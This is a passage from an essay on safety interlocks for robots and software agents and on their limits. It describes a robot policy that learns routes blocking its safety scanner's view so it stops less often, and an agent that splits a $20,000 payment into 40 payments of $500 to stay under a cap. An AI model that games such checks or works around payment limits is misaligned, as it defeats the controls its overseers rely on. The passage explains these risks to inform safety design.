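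A scanner can enforce that distance without any AI, but it typically scans only one horizontal plane near the floor, so it may miss a hand reaching down or a shelf that sticks out at head height. Distance is also a poor measure of the danger from a robot carrying boiling water. The team could add sensors and restrict what the robot carries. If each protective stop reduces the policy's reward, training may favour routes where something blocks the scanner's view, because the robot stops less often there, and counting stops would make those routes look safer.

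Fixed limits on a software agent can be very good interlocks. A company can withhold passwords, block network addresses, delay deletions and cap payments, all in systems that the agent has no permission to change. These limits are simple and work whatever the model produces. The company should have them in place before it lets the agent act at all.

An agent can also satisfy such rules easily without acting safely. Suppose the bank blocks any payment above $500 and the agent has to settle a false invoice for $20,000. An agent trained to finish its tasks may split the sum into 40 payments of $500, each within the limit. It needs no ill intent to do this, since people split payments for innocent reasons. A cap on the daily total would block this, but the agent may then find another way around, perhaps by spreading the payments over several weeks. There are many more possible ways around the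 rules here than in a reactor with one steam valve.

No instrument measures most of what such an agent could do wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that correct results are hard to specify or check for in general office work, and that harm may come from what the system can do rather than from any failure. If a user asks for help attacking a hospital's network and the agent supplies a working method, the agent has succeeded at its task, and no cap on payments or deletions applies. Prevention then depends on the model refusing, a check that assesses the meaning of the request, or control over who may use the agent.
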